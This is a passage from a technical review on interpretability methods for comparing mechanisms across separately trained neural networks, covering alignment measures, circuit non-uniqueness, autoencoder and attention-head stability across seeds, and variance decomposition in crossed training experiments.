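Matching neurons one-to-one can be too strict. Suppose one network has 100 unrelated features on 100 separate neurons, while the other spreads each feature evenly over 100 neurons. Every correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other then has magnitude 0.1, although a rotation would recover all the features.

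The percentage of features two networks share also means little without the matching rule and similarity threshold used to calculate it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use two rules in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Maximum matching finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above the threshold, while exclusive matching counts a pair only if neither member has another candidate above the threshold. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the first count, but it can reduce the second by giving features additional candidates.

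Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers instead of single neurons. Let X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Because the formula squares the covariances, directions with a lot of variation dominate the result.

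Two examples show how much feature variance can affect CKA. Suppose both networks share a feature with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has a private feature with a standard deviation of 1. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although half of each network's features are missing from the other, and a network's private feature may be the one that determines its answer. Now suppose both networks have the same two features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 10 in the second. CKA falls to 200/10,001, or 0.02.

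Orthogonal alignment, also called Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation R (possibly with a reflection) that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. It measures how similar the geometry of the two layers is, and R can translate activations from one network to the other. But a perfect fit doesn't show that the same neurons have the same functions, because R can mix neurons freely. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so researchers should check the fit on inputs that weren't used to find R.

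None of these measures shows whether a network uses the information it represents, but interchange interventions test this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers propose an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a group of neurons. They then replace those neurons' activations with their activations on another input, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and record how often the network's and the algorithm's outputs agree. One network can score 1 for several algorithms, so two networks that both score 1 for the same algorithm do not necessarily share it.

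### A rotation between separately trained transformers

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single-author preprint by McCann, uses Procrustes alignment to compare nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in seed. It also compares small two-layer transformers trained to track nested brackets.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. After a rotation estimated from one batch of text, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which suggests that the axes of one model's residual stream are unrelated to those of another's.

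The high reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem. In the small transformers, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so an autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well without finding its features in them. A stricter test is whether each feature becomes active on the same text in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is still far from full agreement.

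Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and compared the directions in which the autoencoders write their features. Without any rotation, matching directions in the intermediate layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, and the closest match among several thousand would be below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the writing directions align across models while the reading directions don't. But each autoencoder has to write into its own model's rotated activations, so a random rotation should have destroyed this match as well. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, in which case the agreement comes from the analysis, not the language models.

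The abstract also claims that a rotation transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but reports experiments only on unrotated ones. In Pythia, these changed other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the source model's. McCann describes this as inverted transfer, but the measure records only the size of a change, not its direction.

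McCann compared one of the small transformers with four others that had the same fixed input and output weights. Their outputs were nearly identical, but their components agreed much less. Even after a search for the best alignment, the effects of removing each of ten components from the first network correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing their counterparts. Poor matching of heads may partly explain this, because the search started from 16 random orderings of the heads, and two layers of four heads have 576 possible orderings. Every comparison was between models with the same architecture, so the preprint doesn't show whether a rotation could align models with different architectures.

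### Several explanations of one network

Two analyses can disagree even when they examine the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that gave the right answer every time on their own. They also tested two algorithms, which compute different intermediate values:

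| Inputs A, B | A or B | Not both | Only B | Only A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two algorithms compute XOR in different ways. The first computes "A or B" and "not both" and outputs 1 if both values are 1. The second computes "only A" and "only B" and outputs 1 if either value is 1. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 in the same network, and there were 159 perfect ways to assign their variables to neurons.

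Some of the 85 circuits may be others with a few harmless connections added, and larger tasks may allow fewer alternatives than XOR does. Still, two researchers could study this network, meet the field's usual criteria and report different algorithms. If each had studied a different network, they might have concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in small networks trained on logical tasks, larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. A researcher who extracts one circuit from a narrow network and one from a wide network is therefore choosing from different numbers of candidates, and could mistake a difference caused by that choice for an effect of width on the mechanism.

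In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a mixed control, and ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition in each model. The search removes connections if replacing what they carry has little effect on the output.

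Connections found for one band also helped with the others, although the resulting 75 circuits looked specialised. Different bands produced different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. In the four larger models, however, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models' internal representations could be swapped between bands. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. When a model has two routes for the same information, the search can remove either one, and small differences in the inputs may determine which.

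A procedure that never detects real differences would also find no difference. To check for this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text when given one cue and to give a memorised answer when given another. The procedure detected the difference in the six models where removing components had confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model.

The same study also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide such problems. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem sufficient because of connections that don't belong to it.

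### Testing equivalence without naming the algorithm

If a network fits several algorithms, it may be easier to test whether two networks are equivalent than to say what either one does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes such a test, called Congruity. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For two models, P and Q, the test works as follows:

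1. Change components of P that play no part in the behaviour. This gives variants that should have the same interpretation as P. Do the same for Q.
2. Check whether P's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to Q's. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Make the same check starting from Q.
3. Repeat this many times. If P and Q have the same interpretation, each model's own variant should win about half of the checks.

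The score is 1 if the variants win half of the checks, and 0 if they win all or none of them. Ten rounds give 20 checks, and 14 wins would then give a score of 0.6.

The researchers tried this on models that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with one another. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but sorting networks averaged 0.01 with counting networks. The networks for each algorithm had different architectures and weights, so the test was evidently not just detecting similar designs.

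They then applied Congruity to the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These scores fit the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and design details, which could make activations more similar within a family even if both families used the same algorithm.

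The test also needs a known circuit to show which components are safe to change. The GPT-2 and Pythia comparison used circuits from the earlier studies, so it too has the problem that several circuits can be valid. The formula also has a weakness. If P's variants always win and Q's never do, exactly half of all the checks succeed and the score is 1. This could happen if Q's variants differ from one another much more than P's do. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal it.

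### Variation that comes from the analysis

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its own random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

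Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison at three sizes, using a Gemini model that turns texts into vectors. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and matched each feature to at most one other.

| Features in the autoencoder | Matched with a second seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

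The share of matched features falls as the autoencoder grows, but their number rises. Peng and colleagues argue that this is compatible with a fixed set of features in the language model. In their theory, an autoencoder of limited size recovers the most common features first, so two autoencoders can agree on those and differ on the rest. In support of this, about 70% of the features in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a counterpart in every larger one, and in the larger autoencoders, common features were more likely to have such counterparts. But the theory assumes a fixed set exists, and repeated matches alone can't show that the language model uses those features in its computation.

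The disagreement also has a mathematical reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a method can recover a unique set of features, apart from their order and scale, if the feature directions overlap little. With more overlap, the same activation can have several explanations. For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could mean that the first two features are active or that only the third is. The survey therefore recommends treating an autoencoder's features as one valid decomposition and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

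Any comparison between two networks therefore needs a baseline from analysing one network twice, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. An untrained network provides a second baseline. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights scored about as high on automated interpretability ratings as those from trained transformers. A random network still receives structured text, and some of that structure probably survives in its activations. Readable features therefore don't show that training built a mechanism, and similar features in two trained networks may reflect the text both received.

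Circuit searches have their own kind of instability, because the result depends on the examples that researchers use. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this by deleting random examples many times and running the search on each remaining set. The method keeps a component only if the search selects it with a probability above τ. If p is the chance of deleting each example, the decision then stays the same, with high confidence, after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

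r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. This guarantee applies to one fixed network. The paper also compares circuits across random seeds, but it does so by repeating the search without retraining the network, so a certified circuit could still be absent from a retrained network.

### Evidence for "same" and "different"

These problems suggest a minimum standard for each of the four levels at which networks can agree.

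| Level | Evidence for "same" | Evidence for "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The same answers, including the same errors, on ordinary and unusual inputs | A repeatable difference on at least one input |
| Algorithm | Both networks pass interchange interventions for one algorithm, and rival algorithms fail | An intervention for which two algorithms predict different outputs, and each network follows a different one |
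| Representation | An alignment that works on new inputs, does better than matched noise and untrained networks, and carries activations that the other network can use | Agreement clearly below that of one network analysed twice, under every harmless change the architecture allows |
| Components | After alignment, matching components have the same effects when researchers remove or swap them | Different effects, despite a search that can realign a scrambled copy of one network |

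A rival algorithm may also pass the same test, as in the XOR network. Researchers can then claim only that both networks are compatible with the same algorithms. Different circuit diagrams do not by themselves show that two networks use different mechanisms. Before concluding that they do, researchers should test each circuit on the other's inputs, or exchange the corresponding parts, and repeat the search within each network to see how much its diagrams vary.

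When a claim rests on individual features, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes its concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the feature has other effects. Two networks with matching feature directions could still give different results on these checks, for example if one has a second route that carries the same information. The networks would then share a representation but differ in how their components use it.

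## What stays the same across seeds in language models

Retraining a language model with the same architecture and data but a new seed is the most direct way to find out which parts of its mechanism depend on chance. Matching the components of the two models is difficult because their residual streams may be rotated relative to each other, and sparse autoencoders add their own variation. Attention patterns avoid both problems because they show which tokens a head attends to, and the tokens are the same in both models for a given prompt.

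Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared the attention patterns of 1,210 transformers in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and used either the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. The researchers trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations were GPT-2 small, one with each optimiser, which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens from a different text collection.

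### Matching heads by attention pattern

A head's attention pattern for one prompt is a table with a row for each token, which lists the shares of attention that the token gives to itself and to the tokens before it. Bali and colleagues picked one run of each configuration as the anchor and calculated the stability of each of its heads as follows:

1. Take a head from the same layer of another run, write out both heads' tables as long lists of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity of the lists.
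2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the other runs.

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same attention pattern in the same layer. In an 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the last layer. In nearly all the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

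The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The 12-layer models also differ from the others in width and training text, so the comparison between the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models is better evidence for an effect of depth. When the researchers allowed a head to match any head in the other network, most best matches still came from the same layer, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

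Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that similarity scores fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute the fall to greater variation in how tokens interact, but part of it comes from the measure itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same for every head, and the next few rows can differ only slightly. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly, their similarity is 0.68 on a prompt of 5 tokens and 0.30 on a prompt of 50, although neither head has changed its behaviour.

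### How to read the stability score

The score uses only the best match, so it rises with the number of candidates. If the heads of two runs were unrelated, with similarities spread evenly and independently between 0.2 and 0.6, the average similarity would be 0.4. But the best of 8 candidates would average 0.56, the best of 16 would average 0.58 and the best of 64 would average 0.59. A stability of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, and it doesn't mean that runs share 70% of their heads.

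Bali and colleagues found slightly higher scores when they allowed matches from any layer, which they attribute to the wider choice of candidates. The gap between the most and least stable layers was also modestly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8, and a wider choice of candidates may have contributed to that too.

The matching also allows several heads to share one partner. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will have a good match in any run with one such head in that layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, while those in the middle layers are the most distinctive. The dip in stability could therefore partly reflect the greater variety of patterns in the middle layers. One could check this by comparing each head's similarity to its best match with its similarity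 to an arbitrary head from the same layer of the other run.

Heads with similar attention patterns can also have different functions. Heads often give most of their attention to the first token. If two heads each give it 90% and split the remaining 10% among different tokens, their attention rows have a similarity of about 0.99, although the 10% may be the part that matters. The pattern also shows only which tokens a head reads from, so two heads could read from the same token and copy different information.

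Bali and colleagues tested how much each head matters by setting one head's output to zero at a time and measuring the increase in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually follow. Within each layer, they correlated the heads' stability with these increases. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, so in later layers the less stable heads seemed to matter more than the more stable ones.

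They conclude that the most important components may be the hardest to find again in another run. A less worrying explanation is that heads with near-copies in their own layer look both stable and unimportant. Such a head is easy to match in another run, and removing it does little harm because the copies compensate, as the spare induction heads did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Each correlation is also based on only 8 to 16 heads from a single run.

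The residual stream appeared more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it, but Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment and the heads with the best-match score. The higher number for the residual stream therefore does not by itself show greater stability. Greater stability is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to similar totals.

### Weight decay and stability

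Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, the average size of a layer's query weights correlated negatively with its stability, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. This gave Bali and colleagues a reason to test AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the update that reduces the error.

AdamW clearly increased head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity on new text and the similarity of the residual streams were nearly the same with either optimiser. A training choice with little effect on performance can therefore change how much attention patterns differ between runs.

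It is less clear that the heads' functions became more repeatable, because smaller query weights also make attention more even, and this alone raises the similarity between patterns. Suppose one head splits its attention between two tokens 90% to 10%, and another does the reverse. The cosine similarity between their patterns is 0.22. If we halve both heads' queries and leave everything else unchanged, the shares become 75% and 25%, and the similarity rises to 0.60, even though the two heads still attend mostly to different tokens.

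In the extreme case, heads with no query signal would attend evenly to everything and match perfectly across runs. The unchanged perplexity rules out this extreme, but a milder version could explain part of the gain. Researchers could test for it by checking whether AdamW also makes heads within one layer more alike, or by exchanging information between matched heads.

### Heads that carry an answer

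He and colleagues tested function directly by replacing activations. In their parity networks, which had only six hidden units each, the smallest sufficient groups contained two to four units, or a third to two thirds of the internal state.

They tested language models on the name-completion task known as indirect-object identification. A prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "After Anna and Tom left the station, Tom handed a ticket to". The answer is Anna, the indirect object of the sentence. In a matching donor prompt, Anna hands over the ticket, so the answer is Tom. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the donor prompt. The replacement succeeded if the model then ranked Tom above Anna.

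For each model, they selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested every combination on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The table gives the percentage success rate of the best set of each size and the number of heads needed to exceed each of three thresholds. The 98% column is derived from the success rates.

| Model | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | Needed for 90% | Needed for 95% | Needed for 98% |
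|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | 98.2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The five models that differ only in seed all need two heads at the 90% threshold and three at the 98% threshold; the number differs between them only at 95%. Because the threshold determines whether the head counts match, the success rates are more informative. The best pair of heads succeeds between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time across seeds, so the seeds differ only in degree.

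The count can also depend on the choice of prompts. GPT-2 small and two of the other models pass the 90% threshold by less than one percentage point. With 2,048 pairs, the standard error of a success rate near 90% is about 0.65 points, so any of these three models could fall below the threshold on a new set of prompts.

He and colleagues also followed the model with seed 21 through the second half of its training. At five checkpoints between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, its best pair succeeded 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of the time. At the 95% threshold, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back to two, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. So a difference of one head can arise within a single run. The success rates varied by 2.6 points across these checkpoints and by 7 points across the five seeds, so when training stopped probably doesn't explain the whole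 difference between seeds, though the researchers traced only one model this way.

GPT-2 small is much less like the others, and its best pair succeeds less than half the time, but it differs from them in more than its seed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on its own text collection, while the five other models come from a Stanford project that used an open collection and its own training recipe. The Stanford models also differ slightly in design, because they divide the attention scores in layer l by l + 1, counting layers from 0, before turning them into shares. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-2 small needs an extra head.

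The positions of the sufficient pairs are more consistent than one might expect from the stability scores for middle layers. In each of the five Stanford models, only one pair passes at 90%. One of its heads is in layer 8, and the other is in layer 10 in four models and layer 9 in the fifth. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are in layers 7 and 8 and belong to a group that earlier researchers called S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. The pairs in the Stanford models may work the same way, but the replacement test shows only that they carry the answer, not how.

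The head numbers within layer 8 are 4, 0, 7, 6 and 7. The repeated 7 has no significance, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. With 12 heads per layer, at least two of five models would share a number about 62% of the time by chance.

### Attention to the previous token

Trott studied a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token and is the first component of the induction circuit. The study used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on sentences from ten English stories and measured the average share of attention each head gave to the previous token.

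These runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine seeds to each of five Pythia sizes. A new seed changes both the starting weights and what is in each training batch. The software shuffles whole documents before joining them into training sequences, so the sequences themselves also differ between runs. Any difference between seeds could therefore come from the starting weights or the data, while a result that is the same for all seeds holds despite changes in both.

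Strong attention to the previous token consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention across all sizes and seeds. The curves of two models of the same size with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

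These correlations overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The shared onset is better evidence of agreement, and it roughly matches when induction heads formed in the models of Olsson and colleagues. But all the Pythia runs use the same batch size and type of learning-rate schedule, which may help to determine the timing.

Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and it peaked higher. The difference in peaks has the same problem as the best-match score, because Trott took the highest value across a model's heads, and larger models have more heads.

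The layer in which these heads formed was less consistent. In the model with 14 million parameters, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. An induction circuit requires only that the previous-token head be in an earlier layer than the induction head, so either layer may work. Trott also tried a second measure, dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the current one. It led to the same conclusions about timing but not about layer, so the evidence on layer is weaker. Both measures describe only attention, and Trott notes that they don't establish what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

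### Answers, linguistic information and neurons

Models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often these models agreed on multiple-choice science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Models that disagree this often cannot be carrying out exactly the same computation, even if they share many mechanisms.

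The information inside the models was more consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, on seven tasks. These included identifying parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names and sentiment. For a given model size, the probes' scores followed similar curves across seeds. They began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000.

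The researchers' measurements support the claim that similar information is available in each model, but not their broader conclusion that representations remain similar across seeds. They trained separate probes for each model, so probes could succeed in two models that store parts of speech in entirely different directions. They measured angles between probes only for successive checkpoints of the same run.

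Two of the runs, both with 410 million parameters, were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and unusual final accuracy. A comparison of two seeds that happened to include one of these runs would give a misleading picture of normal variation.

Individual neurons recur much less often than linguistic information does. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation. As with any matching of single neurons, the low percentage does not mean the models share so few features.

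### From one run to the next

The functions that recur most reliably in these studies are simple and useful for almost any text, such as attending to the previous token. More specific functions can also recur, since a few late heads carry the name in all five Stanford models. The exact positions of the heads are less consistent. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Biderman and co-workers on the study of training, reviews further evidence of this. Rivière and Trott found that the layers containing the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses varied with the seed. Tigges and co-workers found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across training and model size, while the neurons involved changed considerably.

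A claim such as "a head about three quarters of the way through the network helps to carry the name" is therefore more likely to hold for a new run than a claim about head 7 in layer 8. But even the more general claim may not hold. Biderman and co-workers cite studies in which high-level mechanisms varied widely between runs, as did the models' behaviour on unusual inputs.

These seed studies cover models with at most 410 million parameters. He and colleagues also examined seven larger or more recent models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, but had only one run of each. To recall a country's capital, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 needed two heads at the 90% threshold, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three. Without repeated runs, we cannot tell whether this difference comes from size, the seed or other differences in training.

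Trends in small models do not establish what to expect from larger ones. Bali and colleagues found that attention patterns in the middle layers varied more between runs in deeper models. Trott found that previous-token attention developed more similarly in two models of different sizes when both were larger. Both trends could continue, because a function can appear at a consistent point in training even if the heads that perform it vary.

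Testing whether a large model learns the same mechanisms with different seeds requires training it several times. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models trained with different seeds, but their intermediate checkpoints are not public. Developers of frontier models do not publish repeated training runs, so outside researchers cannot check whether a mechanism found in such a model would form again if the developer retrained the model.

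## Experiments that separate architecture, initialisation and training noise

In most of the repeated Pythia runs, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the training batches. To separate their effects, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other fixed. A crossed design extends this to all the suspected causes by testing every combination of their settings. With two architectures, three initialisation scales, ten seeds for the starting weights and five for the data order, this takes 2 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 300 runs.

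The design also needs repeat runs that keep all four factors the same. Any difference between these runs is hardware noise, which comes from rounding. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) lists this noise among the causes of unstable training but doesn't measure its size. Without repeats, an experimenter could mistake hardware noise for an effect of the seeds.

### Dividing up the variation

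The following table shows invented values of distance irrelevance, multiplied by 100, for 16 runs on modular addition. Each cell holds two identical repeats.

| Attention | Weight seed | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 74, 72 | 68, 66 |
| Learned | 2 | 50, 48 | 52, 50 |
| Constant | 1 | 42, 40 | 36, 34 |
| Constant | 2 | 42, 40 | 44, 42 |

A variance decomposition writes each result y as a sum:

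y = μ + A + W + D + AW + AD + WD + AWD + e

Here μ is the overall average, and A, W and D are the average effects of architecture, weight seed and data order. The terms with two or three letters are interactions. AW, for example, is the part of a weight seed's effect that differs between architectures. The last term, e, is the difference between identical repeats. Adding initialisation scale as a fourth factor would increase the number of effects from seven to 15.

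The overall average is 50. Runs with learned attention average 60 and those with constant attention 40, so architecture shifts the average by 10 in either direction. Weight seed 1 averages 54 and weight seed 2 averages 46, a shift of 4. If the two effects only added up, learned attention with weight seed 1 would average 50 + 10 + 4 = 64. It averages 70, so the interaction contributes another 6. Because every combination has the same number of runs, the variance among the four combination averages is the sum of the squared shifts, 10² + 4² + 6² = 152.

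| Source of variation (invented data) | Shift | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 10 | 100 | 63.3% |
| Weight seed | 4 | 16 | 10.1% |
| Data order | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Architecture × weight seed | 6 | 36 | 22.8% |
| Weight seed × data order | 2 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Other interactions | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Identical repeats | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |

The interaction between architecture and weight seed is larger than the average effect of the seed. Changing the seed shifts the result by 20 points with learned attention, but by only 4 points, in the opposite direction, with constant attention. A researcher would therefore report a 32-point difference between the architectures using only weight seed 1, but an 8-point difference using only weight seed 2.

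These shares describe the 16 runs but give little information about new seeds. The architecture effect is 32 points with one weight seed and 8 with the other, so its average of 20 has a standard error of 12. Treating the 16 runs as independent and estimating the error from the small differences between repeats would give a standard error of about 0.7, which is far too low. More repeats would not help, because the uncertainty comes from having only two weight seeds.

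The share explained by a factor that the experimenter sets also depends on how much it is varied. Going from constant to fully learned attention covers the whole range, whereas a small change in the learning rate covers little of its range. A result such as "architecture explains 63%" therefore applies to the levels chosen. The result also depends on what is averaged over. *Position*, the 2026 paper by Biderman and co-workers, points out that studying a phenomenon across seeds usually means treating seed-specific details as noise. Here those details are part of the question, so the decomposition needs separate terms for the seeds.

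### Networks that cannot share their starting weights

The main obstacle to a crossed design is that networks of different shapes cannot start from the same weights. A layer of width 128 needs a 128 × 128 matrix and a layer of width 512 needs a 512 × 512 matrix, so "weight seed 7" is a different random draw in each network. The weight seeds are then nested within architecture, meaning that each seed's draw exists in only one architecture, and the model becomes

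y = μ + A + W(A) + D + …

where W(A) is the effect of a draw within its own architecture. This term combines W with AW. In the invented table, a nested analysis would attribute 33% of the variance to weight seeds and could not show that most of this comes from an interaction. It could still estimate the average difference between architectures, provided there are many seeds for each.

Researchers can cross architectures with initial weights if the weight matrices have the same shapes. Zhong and colleagues' attention rate meets this condition because it changes how the network uses its attention shares without changing the size of any matrix. At a rate of zero, the query and key weights still exist but have no effect. Replacing the activation function also preserves the shapes. Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU in their transformers and found very similar results. But the same initial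 weights don't guarantee the same starting conditions, since the two activation functions let different amounts of signal through.

Two networks with the same seed and matching shapes can still start with different weights. If one program creates the layers in a different order or draws one extra random number, all later weights change. Saving the starting weights to a file and loading that file into both networks is safer.

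Researchers can give networks of different shapes some of the same starting weights. Networks that differ only in depth or MLP width can start with the same embeddings. A four-layer network can also use a two-layer network's starting weights in two of its layers. If a weight matrix is wider in one network, researchers can copy the smaller network's random weights into one block of it, scaling them down because the larger matrix has more inputs. The remaining weights are drawn separately, so the initialisations match only partly.

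Another remedy is to directly set the property of the random draw that matters. Researchers could give two differently shaped networks the same initial embeddings, edited to strengthen one frequency, and check whether both learn that frequency. The rest of the draw would still differ between the networks.

### What to hold equal

Architectures also differ in size and in how much compute they need, and no comparison can equalise everything. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, excluding embeddings. Four layers of width 128 therefore have about 786,000 weights, the same as one layer of width 256. Matching these two networks by parameter count changes both depth and width. Under the usual initialisation rule, it also makes the typical starting weight about 30% smaller in the wider network.

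Matching compute means training both networks with the same total number of arithmetic operations, so the one that needs fewer operations per step trains for more steps. This suits the practical question of which mechanism a fixed amount of compute produces. But if a mechanism forms late in training, that network may learn it only because it trained for longer.

Comparing networks at the same loss helps to show that different mechanisms can support the same performance. However, the loss is itself a result of training. If one architecture reached the target loss in only a third of its runs and the other in all of them, a comparison of successful runs would set an unusual minority of the first architecture's runs against a typical sample of the second's. The experimenter should choose one form of matching before training and use saved checkpoints to report results for the others.

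The best learning rate can also differ between designs, so using one value for both may handicap one of them. Tuning the rate separately for each design is fairer if both get the same number of trials and the final comparison uses none of the tuning seeds.

### Finding when the outcome is settled

A crossed design shows which factors matter but not when they take effect. To find out when, researchers can copy a network partway through training and continue training the copies under different conditions.

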